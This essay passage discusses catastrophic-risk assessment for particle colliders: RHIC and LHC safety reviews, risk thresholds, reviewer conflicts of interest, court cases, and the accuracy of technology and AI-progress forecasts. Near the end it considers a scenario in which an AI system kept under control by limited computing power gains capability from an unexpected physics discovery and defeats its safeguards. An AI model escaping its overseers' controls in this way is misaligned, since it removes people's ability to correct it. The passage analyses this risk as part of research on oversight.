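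Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable and many find it irrational. He sides with the critics. Nobody would accept an industry killing 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes. Humans may also be able to reduce the natural risk by finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids. According to Parson, Posner thought the roughly $4 million spent each year on the asteroid threat was too little. Comparing a collider with a danger that society has neglected is a poor way to show that the collider is safe enough. The comparison is more useful for deciding where to spend money on safety, since it would be odd to worry about a risk of 10⁻¹² a year while ignoring one of 10⁻⁸.

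### Whether strict limits would stop everything

Critics say that progress would become impossible if people applied Kent's stricter limits to everything they do. He replies that regulators already enforce limits of one in a million, and that nobody has shown which activities a stricter rule for catastrophes would prevent. He would reconsider the rule if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

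Some natural evidence is strong enough to meet even his strictest limit. For vacuum decay from proton collisions, cosmic-ray evidence puts the risk at no more than about 10⁻³⁰ for a whole LHC programme. But that figure assumes the argument is correct. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 10⁻¹¹ a year. Such a small number is hard to defend after assuming that one's own reasoning is wrong. The critics therefore have a good case against the two stricter limits, but a weaker one against the limit of 1.6 in 10 billion, which requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below about 1.6 in a million.

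Setting limits for one danger at a time can also mislead. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when society faces several possible catastrophes, even if each would be worth averting on its own.

Very large stakes cause a further problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people by magic unless a passer-by hands over his wallet. If the passer-by gives the threat one chance in 10²⁰ of being real, keeping the wallet means ten billion expected deaths. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number. Anyone who always minimises expected deaths will therefore obey whoever makes the most extravagant threat.

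Counting future lives, as Kent does, brings collider safety close to this problem. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a one in 10¹⁶ chance of extinction means ten expected deaths. An objector could then stop an experiment by inventing a disaster that physicists could not rule out with that much confidence.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, still defends multiplying probability by impact. He says that RHIC's weakest bound allowed about 100,000 deaths among people then alive, or very roughly 10¹³ if future lives count. (The first number uses the bound that he had halved in 2015, and his 2003 assumptions would give closer to 10¹² for the second.) But he now sets three conditions that people should meet before such numbers sway them too far:

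- They should be confident of a lower bound on the probability.
- They should be confident of an upper bound on the impact.
- They should look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is as large or larger.

The stranger's threat meets none of the three conditions. Nobody can show that its probability is above any particular number, the stranger can keep raising the stakes, and handing over the wallet, rather than keeping it, might be fatal under an equally unlikely hypothesis. The conditions do not determine how much to discount a threat that meets only some of them, and Kent leaves open how much such worries should reduce the impact that people count.

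The case against RHIC also fails the condition on probability, because cosmic rays provide only an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe. To justify cancelling the collider, a critic would need some reason to think the risk was real. Kent could still fairly ask whether the bound was good enough, because RHIC's defenders had offered it as proof of safety.

### How an estimate changes the verdict

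Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, compares RHIC with a lottery. If a lottery sells 5 million tickets, someone eventually wins. RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it runs, because the laws of nature may not allow it. Both kinds of uncertainty matter, and an estimate has to combine them:

probability of disaster = (chance that the laws of nature allow it) × (chance that the experiment causes it if they do)

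Cosmic-ray evidence limits only the last term. Someone who thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets can therefore divide Dar and colleagues' bound by 1,000. The risk is then at most 2 in 100 billion, or 0.12 expected deaths instead of 120. Kent warns that the terms must be combined carefully, because the bounds also depend on theory and one mistake could undermine both terms.

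A full estimate can differ from the bound by far more. Jaffe and colleagues calculated a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet in ten years, which is below even the limit of 10⁻²² a year. But if their argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in a million chance of disaster, Ord and colleagues' allowance for mistakes raises the risk to 1 in 10 billion, or 0.6 expected deaths.

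An upper bound on the risk is the right number to use when someone claims that the bound alone proves an experiment safe. A cost-benefit analysis should use an estimate of the risk, because comparing the worst possible risk with the expected benefits biases the result against the experiment. Posner made that comparison for RHIC, but he also set a low value on human life, which biased his result in RHIC's favor.

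The table applies three decision rules to Dar and colleagues' bound, first alone and then with the 1 in 1,000 chance that the laws of nature allow the disaster. The bound passes Posner's test only if each life is valued at $50,000. At $5 million a life, the risk would cost $1 billion and the bound would fail.

| Decision rule | Bound alone (2 in 100 million over ten years) | With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the disaster is possible |
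|---|---|---|
| Kent: well under one expected death | 120 deaths: fails | 0.12 deaths: borderline |
| Asteroid test: below about 10⁻⁹ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year: narrowly fails | 2 × 10⁻¹² a year: passes |
| Posner: the risk costs less than the $400 million net benefit | $10 million: passes | $10,000: passes |

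## Choosing who assesses and who decides

A collider can pass one of these rules and fail another, so the verdict depends partly on who chooses the rule and who supplies the probability. For RHIC and the LHC, the laboratories that wanted to run the machines chose the assessors.

### The RHIC panel

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, convened four physicists to write the RHIC review: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson writes that three of them were experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC and later did. That count is probably too high, because Jaffe and Wilczek are theorists. But theorists also had something to gain, since RHIC would test the theory of quarks and gluons that Wilczek helped create.

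Johnson quotes an interview that Jaffe gave to an MIT student newspaper in August 1999, before the panel had finished its review. Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" and said Marburger was in a difficult position, because ignoring the question would damage the laboratory's reputation but appointing a panel would make people think there was a real problem. By the end of September the panel had concluded that there was no reason to delay RHIC. Yudkowsky was not worried about colliders himself, but he later called the review a work of public relations because everyone had known in advance what answer it was supposed to give.

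People who think a question is absurd are unlikely to search hard for ways the answer might be yes, though the answer they expect may still be right.

Dar and colleagues, who wrote the supernova study, were at CERN, which was planning similar collisions, so a delay at RHIC might have led to one at their own laboratory. Even so, the two teams found serious weaknesses in each other's bounds, which shows that scientists with the same stake can criticise each other's methods. But both teams overstated how reassuring the bounds were, and it was outsiders who objected.

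### How the RHIC report changed

In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance" and that Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk, 2 in 100 million over ten years, was 100 million times lower than RHIC's safety required. Kent pointed out that a risk 100 million times higher would mean 2 expected disasters in ten years, so RHIC would have counted as safe even if it was likely to destroy the Earth within five years.

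The second version, from May 2000, dropped these reassurances and the phrase "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues now conceded that their bounds had gaps, and stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient by themselves.

Kent thought this response was adequate scientifically, but not as public policy. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and the press had widely reported its reassurances. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public that the case had changed. In April 2003, almost three years after RHIC started running, the laboratory's website still sent readers to the first version. According to Johnson, Brookhaven later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

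Kent's complaint seems fair, even though officials might well have approved RHIC again on the theoretical argument alone. They had approved it on a different argument, and nobody asked them to consider the new one.

### The LHC reviews

CERN commissioned its first review of the LHC from a six-member group that reported in 2003. CERN described the members as independent scientists, although one worked at CERN. Another, Jes Madsen, had supplied one of the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* rates this group as the least dominated by insiders of the groups that assessed the two colliders.

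In 2007, CERN's management set up a second group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, in response to questions from journalists and the public. Its members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. The first version of their report listed all five as members of CERN's theory division, and CERN never presented them as independent.

For black holes, the group relied on the study by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano was helping to judge his own work. Giddings was not affiliated with CERN while he was writing the study, but CERN had already granted him a visiting position, which he held in 2009.

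Giddings and Mangano gave their study to the group before other physicists could read it. In May 2008 the study and the group's report went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the organisation's governing council. Five physicists assessed both documents for the committee: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. They were not CERN theorists, but some had a stake in the LHC. Braun-Munzinger, for example, worked on ALICE, its main heavy-ion experiment.

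CERN released both documents only after the committee had reviewed them favourably. Plaga published his objections seven weeks later, about a month before the LHC was due to start. If CERN had released the study when the group received it, critics would have had more time to find problems and CERN more time to deal with them.

The conclusions also became stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance". The safety group turned this into "no conceivable danger", and the committee's panel then said that the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. The panel also called the astronomical data "irrefutable", while Giddings and Mangano had called it "solid". Anyone who read only the last document would have thought the case stronger than Giddings and Mangano did.

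### The case for relying on specialists

CERN's best defence is that few people outside particle physics can check the arguments. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory who had trained in immunology, calculated that the LHC might end the world slightly more than five years after its first full-energy collisions. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director at a German institute for gravitational physics, to comment, and he found the argument invalid and self-contradictory. A judge could hardly have found these flaws alone, and might have been impressed that Rössler had published more than 300 scientific papers.

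*The Black Hole Case* contains a smaller example, an error that a specialist would probably have noticed. Johnson criticises the committee's panel for citing the Sun as evidence of safety, which he says Giddings and Mangano never did. They did use the Sun, to rule out stable black holes with an electric charge.

CERN's defenders also point out that physicists value their own lives and love their children. Johnson replies that nobody accuses them of wanting a disaster. He asks whether physicists, who have more to gain from the experiment, would accept a small risk that other people would consider too large. The RHIC panel's comfort with a bound of 1 in 10,000 suggests that some might.

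Scientists can also misjudge dangers to themselves. Johnson describes how George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who worked on the first atomic bomb, watched the Trinity test from an earth mound five miles away. He expected a yield of about 1 kiloton and thought he was very safe, but the yield was 18.6 kilotons.

Ellis knew the physics but still made a bad argument in public. In August 2008 he told an audience at CERN that the best way to end the debate was to get the LHC working, because that would show within weeks that the safety group was right. But even a dangerous black hole would take thousands of years to grow, so a few weeks of normal running could not prove the group right.

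Specialists have to check the physics, but a careful outsider can see whether a summary claims more than the study behind it, or whether anyone has answered an objection. Specialists have no more authority than anyone else on how much risk other people should accept.

### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC went to court in several places.

| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | Outcome |
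|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2008 | An order against CERN | Dismissed, because a treaty makes CERN immune |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | Emergency measures to stop the LHC from starting | Refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
| Germany, 2008–2010 | An order for Germany to use its CERN membership to prevent full-power running | Unsuccessful in every court, including the Federal Constitutional Court |
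| Hawaii, 2008–2010 | An environmental study by the US agencies that helped to fund the LHC | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, and again on appeal |

In the Hawaii case, Walter Wagner, who had already sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho represented themselves. They relied on a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. According to *The Black Hole Case*, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that American funding and participation did not make the LHC a federal project under that law. She suggested that the plaintiffs' disagreement was about policy and belonged in politics, but wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". In 2010 an appeals court added that the feared harm was speculative and that the US government did not control the collider.

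Even a victory would only have required the agencies to write an environmental study, and they could have gone ahead once it was finished.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the substance of the complaint. In 2010 it refused to hear the case because the plaintiff had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. The court held that general distrust of physical theory was not enough, and that the size of the feared damage did not remove the need for an explanation. This rule is reasonable, because without it anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

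American law makes it almost as hard to challenge a federal laboratory such as Brookhaven. Johnson explains that people can sue the federal government only where it has consented by law, and that neither of the two main laws suits such a challenge. The first, the Federal Tort Claims Act, allows compensation for harm that has already happened, which would not help if the harm killed everyone. It also excludes decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion. The second, the Administrative Procedure Act, mainly covers how agencies make rules and decide cases, and barely covers experiments they run themselves. Congress passed both in 1946, before federal agencies ran much large-scale science.

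### Judging science that a court cannot follow

Johnson thinks judges could decide such cases without settling the physics. In *The Black Hole Case*, he proposes that they examine the people who made the safety case and how they made it, much as judges already assess the credibility of witnesses. He divides the inquiry into four parts: weak theory, mistakes in the work, group psychology and self-interest.

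To judge the theory, a court would look at how new it is and how often the safety argument has changed. The 1999 argument that colliders could not make black holes lasted two years. In 2003, CERN's group argued that any black holes would evaporate. The next year William Unruh, a respected expert on evaporation, published doubts about this, and in 2008 CERN turned to an argument based on white dwarfs. Johnson concludes that the theory was changing too fast to be a firm basis for a safety argument.

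Only the first of these changes seems to have been a reversal, since Giddings and Mangano kept evaporation as their first argument. Unruh wrote in 2007 that black holes "almost certainly" radiate, although he thought Hawking's original derivation was unsound. A judge should therefore ask whether each new argument replaced the old one or was added to it, because an added argument strengthens the case.

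A court would look for mistakes by counting the assumptions and checking where the data came from. For example, Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs. The astronomers who wrote it could not have known that anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of a collider. A judge can understand this problem without knowing any astrophysics, and could ask for new measurements.

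Johnson uses the idea of groupthink, in which members of a close group value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. The risk is greatest when the leaders already prefer one answer and the group pays little attention to outsiders. Some of his evidence is weak, such as a joke by Ellis that he treats as a warning to dissenters. At a talk in 2008, Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson has better evidence from the physicist Francesco Calogero, who criticised the RHIC reviews in 2000. Calogero thanked several colleagues without naming them because he did not want to link them to the view that RHIC might be dangerous. A court could investigate further by ordering CERN to hand over internal documents and questioning its staff under oath.

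Johnson compares CERN's self-interest to that of a drug company. He imagines the company declaring a new drug safe on the word of five employees, who relied on research by one of them and by a scientist due to take up a visiting post at the firm. He thinks this would cause a huge scandal, and he sees no reason to treat particle physics differently.

He also found a precedent for acting before anyone is hurt. In the 1940s a railway in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because removing them might cause landslides onto the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only by an unlikely coincidence, but an appeals court reversed his decision in 1946.

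In his 2016 article, Johnson proposes that Congress amend either of the two 1946 laws so that people can challenge dangerous experiments by federal agencies in court. Judges would reach their own view instead of deferring to the agency. He would limit these cases to harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible, to keep ordinary decisions out of court.

The main weakness of these proposals is that they can reveal reasons to distrust a safety argument but can't show whether it is wrong. Almost every large project has committed staff, a tight schedule and complicated studies, so a hostile judge could find grounds to stop any of them. In Ord and colleagues' formula, Johnson's evidence helps to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, but not the chance of disaster if it is, which matters just as much and depends on the physics. So a court that finds a badly run review would usually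 do better to order a new one than to ban the experiment. Johnson thinks a black-hole disaster is very unlikely and takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC.

The work of Johnson, a law professor, shows what an outsider can contribute. In 2009 he repeated Kent's published figure of 1 in 5,000 for the weakest bound in the first RHIC report. A few years later he tried to derive the figure himself, could not, and wrote to Kent, which led to a correction in 2015. By then the figure, which was twice the correct one, had been in print for 11 years.

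### The next collider and two cases from biology

CERN still has time to arrange a better review for the Future Circular Collider, its proposed 91-kilometre ring. Under the timetable it published in 2025, its member states would decide around 2028 whether to build it. The first stage would start in the second half of the 2040s and collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, at energies far below the LHC's. The second stage would collide protons at about 100 TeV in the same tunnel, starting in the 2070s. For that stage, evidence from white dwarfs no longer rules out every dangerous black hole.

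It is not clear whether anyone plans a separate review of catastrophic risk for that stage. Safety at a collider usually means protection from hazards that can injure workers or wreck equipment, such as runaway beams, leaking helium and radiation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) covers these hazards and draws lessons from the LHC for future machines, including this one. In the LHC's 2008 accident, helium escaped much faster than in the worst case that an earlier analysis had considered credible, and CERN then revised its assumptions and protective measures. Revising after an accident is a sensible way to improve workplace safety, but a review of catastrophic risk has to get the worst case right the first time.

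Biologists face a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014. From 2017 it required a panel in the health department, separate from the agency that paid for the research, to review the riskiest proposals. This moved part of the decision away from people with a stake in the research, but the panel saw only the very few proposals that the funding agency sent it. The government announced broader rules in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace them and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

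The warning about mirror bacteria came much earlier in the research. Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror life. Researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

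The 38 scientists had an advantage over CERN's reviewers, who were assessing a machine that had already cost billions and was about to start. The scientists are also more convincing because some of them were arguing against their own research.

### A checklist for a credible review

Besides opposed teams and a limit on risk set in advance, the record of these reviews suggests eight requirements.

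1. **Start before the project is hard to stop.** CERN set up its second LHC group about a year before the planned start, after spending billions.
2. **Let someone other than the laboratory choose the assessors.** Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel, and CERN's management set up the second LHC group.
3. **Declare every stake, and keep authors from judging their own work.** Mangano was in the group that relied on his study.
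4. **Publish the technical study before anyone endorses it.** Outside physicists first saw Giddings and Mangano's study after CERN's committee had approved it.
5. **Let the authors of the study check the summary.** "No risk of any significance" became "any possibility" excluded in two steps.
6. **Answer every serious objection in writing.** Giddings and Mangano did not reply to Plaga's point about lighter black holes.
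7. **Ask someone outside the field to redo the arithmetic.** Kent's doubled figure stayed in print until Johnson tried to derive it.
8. **Return to whoever gave approval when the case or the machine changes.** Brookhaven apparently did not do this when Jaffe and colleagues revised their report, and it did not commission a new assessment when it upgraded RHIC.

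## Forecasting what a discovery will make possible

Cosmic rays provide evidence about the safety of collider experiments, but there is no comparable natural evidence about what dangerous things people might build with a discovery. Assessors can still learn something from earlier forecasts, and those about nuclear energy are a good place to start.

### Nuclear energy from 1904 to 1942

Scientists knew that atoms held enormous energy long before anyone knew how to release it. In a 1904 lecture to British military engineers, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, the chemist Frederick Soddy said that whoever controlled this energy would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth.

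Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in September 1933 that experiments had proved that hopes of using it were "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). His reason, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, was that accelerating protons enough to break a nucleus took far more energy than the nucleus released.

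Rutherford was right about protons, which nuclei repel because both have a positive charge. But neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. In London that autumn, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was thinking about Rutherford's remark when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. If each reaction causes k others, there are kᵍ reactions in generation g. The reaction continues at a constant rate when k is 1, but when k is 2, eighty doublings are enough to split about a kilogram of uranium.

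Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and had the Patent Office keep it secret, which it did until 1949. Wellerstein examines the patent on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and finds that it describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. In its main example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits a bound pair. This chain could never grow, and nobody had observed a bound pair of neutrons. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might emit two free neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy. He mentioned uranium and thorium in an early draft but removed the passage, and he had not expected either element to split.

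Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. A reader who had studied the patent objected that the idea of paired neutrons was less eccentric than it looks now, because Rutherford had proposed it in 1920. Both can be right, because the idea could be respectable at the time and still be a guess.

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938, and physicists could then test whether uranium gave off enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about a chain reaction, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It). Fermi started a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

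| Date | What physicists knew | What a good forecaster could have said |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Radioactive atoms hold vast energy | A weapon is conceivable, but nobody can name a mechanism or a date |
| Late 1933 | Neutrons enter nuclei easily, but no known element multiplies them | A chain reaction within ten years is unlikely, perhaps a few per cent |
| Early 1939 | Neutrons can split uranium | The chance is at least 10%, and experiments will soon settle it |
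| December 1942 | A controlled chain reaction works | A bomb is likely if a government pays for the materials |

These forecasts are reconstructions, and hindsight probably makes them too good. Even so, a forecaster in 1933 could have avoided Rutherford's mistake of treating the failure of one method as evidence against every method.

### How often technology forecasts come true

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins collected 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, to find out how often such forecasts succeed. Mullins could establish what had happened for 435 of them, and counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997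 and 2003.

By this standard, 35% of the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. Forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends were right 48% of the time, while those who relied on expert opinion were right 16% of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did about as well as forecasts for ten, but the scoring was more lenient for longer forecasts, allowing a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a thirty-year one.

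Many forecasts were vague. Mullins used a fixed dictionary to interpret common phrases, excluded eight forecasts that were causal or hedged with words like "perhaps", and rated how much interpretation each of the others needed. Only 22% needed none. Experts in the RAND study predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so they presumably meant something else. Mullins also left out more than 300 forecasts that were clear enough to assess but could not be checked with confidence in the time available.

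Computing may be easier to forecast than most fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight reviewers judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. A futurist rescored the list on the blog AndyHinesight and got similar overall results.

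The most relevant finding for risk assessment comes from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

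These success rates count only things that somebody predicted. They leave out discoveries that hardly anyone expected, like fission, and a risk assessor has to consider those too.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Even predicting what an experiment will find is hard, though the question is precise and the answer comes soon. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) took 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, and described each experiment without its outcome. Human specialists predicted about 20% of the outcomes correctly, and 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed those and got everything else wrong would score 10–13%.

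The specialists did know which questions they could answer. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome very predictable, and about 5% of the time when they thought only the experiment could settle it. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were, though newer models may do better. Knowing which results are predictable is the more useful skill here, because an assessor who knows that a result is unpredictable can plan for several outcomes.

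Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same experiment can give different results each time it is run. *TasteVal*, a benchmark for AI research skills, includes a test in which models predict the scores of AI experiments. To estimate the smallest error anyone could achieve, *TasteVal* (2026) reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds and measured how much the scores changed.

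Predicting which discoveries researchers will make is even harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that one model's forecasts matched later papers more often than other models' did, but its forecasts were also broader, so it remains unclear whether it foresaw anything specific. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models generate a year of future AI papers, which were less varied and less novel than the real ones. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, because the discoveries people fear most are usually unlike the previous year's.

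### Why uses are harder to predict than results

The uses of a result depend on later inventions and prices as well as on the laws of nature, and they can take decades to appear, so it is hard even to practise forecasting them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) assembled 1,585 pairs of research ideas for which the better performer was already known, but nobody has a comparable collection of discoveries with all their eventual uses.

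Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows the difference on a small scale by comparing the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom expected rapid progress, with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
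| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the test scores were close to the forecasts, but the forecasts of revenue and public concern were wrong by factors of two and three. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the revenue error. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure and the fastest growth that many of the forecasters assumed, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

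Test scores can also surprise experts. In late 2025, in one of its regular surveys of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of the 15 problems, so this one result is fragile.

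Other forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

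Correcting for this by assuming that everything will arrive early would be a mistake. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. An assessor also can't simply trust whoever has been right so far, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on the risk of human extinction.

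AI systems may eventually help with such forecasts. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But deciding whether to allow research requires comparing the risk with and without a discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" Even a correct answer can mislead, because discoveries may come mostly in years when the whole field is moving fast, so disaster could be more likely after a discovery that did nothing to cause it.

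### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Szilard faced both halves of the dilemma. In 1934 he could keep his idea secret just by asking, but nobody could have used it. In early 1939, when the danger was much clearer, he urged other physicists not to publish their measurements of neutrons from uranium, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

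Still, for a few months the evidence was good and only a handful of laboratories had it. Assessors could prepare for such a period by agreeing in advance which finding would trigger a review. For nuclear energy, that finding would have been that an element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse, which works for a power station but not for a discovery, because nobody can withdraw a discovery once others know about it.

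### Kent's case for looking first

Kent recently made a forecast of this kind about his own field, the foundations of quantum theory. He thinks physicists may find a deeper theory beneath quantum theory, and that this deeper theory could lead to far more powerful computers. He calls his argument a manifesto for a research programme, and most of its steps need more work.

Quantum theory limits how much anyone can learn about a particle by measuring it. Kent argues that nobody has shown that gravity obeys quantum theory, and that a theory combining the two might allow measurements that reveal more. These "post-quantum" measurements might make new kinds of computing possible. In one altered version of quantum theory, a perfect computer could solve a very hard problem almost as easily as it could check the answer. That would be a large gain for a problem like a huge sudoku, which is quick to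 check but can take an enormous number of steps to fill in. Kent doubts that any real device could be precise enough for this, but thinks a smaller gain is plausible and could make machine learning much more powerful.

| Hypothesis | Kent's credence | Chance if the previous row is true |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum measurements are possible | 0.1 | |
| They allow much more powerful computing in theory | 0.04 | 40% |
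| They do so in practice in the medium term | 0.01 | 25% |

The last column assumes that each credence already includes the steps before it, which seems to be what Kent means. He expects many readers to find his figures high. His colleague Renato Renner has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040. At those odds, the bet favours Kent if the chance that physics will do so is above about 1%.

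Kent supposes that humans may have about 30 years left to direct fundamental physics before AI takes over. If the discovery can be made, he wants humans to make it while they are still designing AI systems and building in safeguards, so he recommends testing quantum theory much more widely. He thinks this would be worthwhile even if his probability estimates were a thousand times too high, unless worries like Pascal's mugging justify heavily discounting the stakes.

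The same premises can support waiting. A small chance of a huge effect makes the question important, but it doesn't show whether to hurry or delay. More powerful computing would also be available to companies that did not yet know how to control what they were building. Kent's recommendation depends on whether a human-friendly future is much more likely if humans make the discovery. He raises this question but doesn't say how probable he thinks it is that the answer is yes.

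Humans may also gain little from making the discovery first. If the AI systems that take over research are trustworthy, they can handle the discovery themselves, and if they are hostile, humans have already lost control. Kent's argument is strongest between these cases, when humans can control an AI system only because its computing power is limited. An unexpected discovery by that system could defeat the safeguards, whereas people who already knew the physics could have planned for it.

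This seems a real advantage, but people would get it from knowing that the physics exists, without building the computers. Physicists are already working towards experiments that would test whether gravity follows quantum theory, and these seem to pose little danger by themselves. However, after a positive result every AI company would know where to look, much as governments did after the news of fission in 1939. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for building the computers than for running the tests.

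### How chains of guesses go wrong

Kent's forecast depends on several uncertain steps, as most forecasts about the uses of a discovery do. An assessor can multiply the steps' probabilities, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

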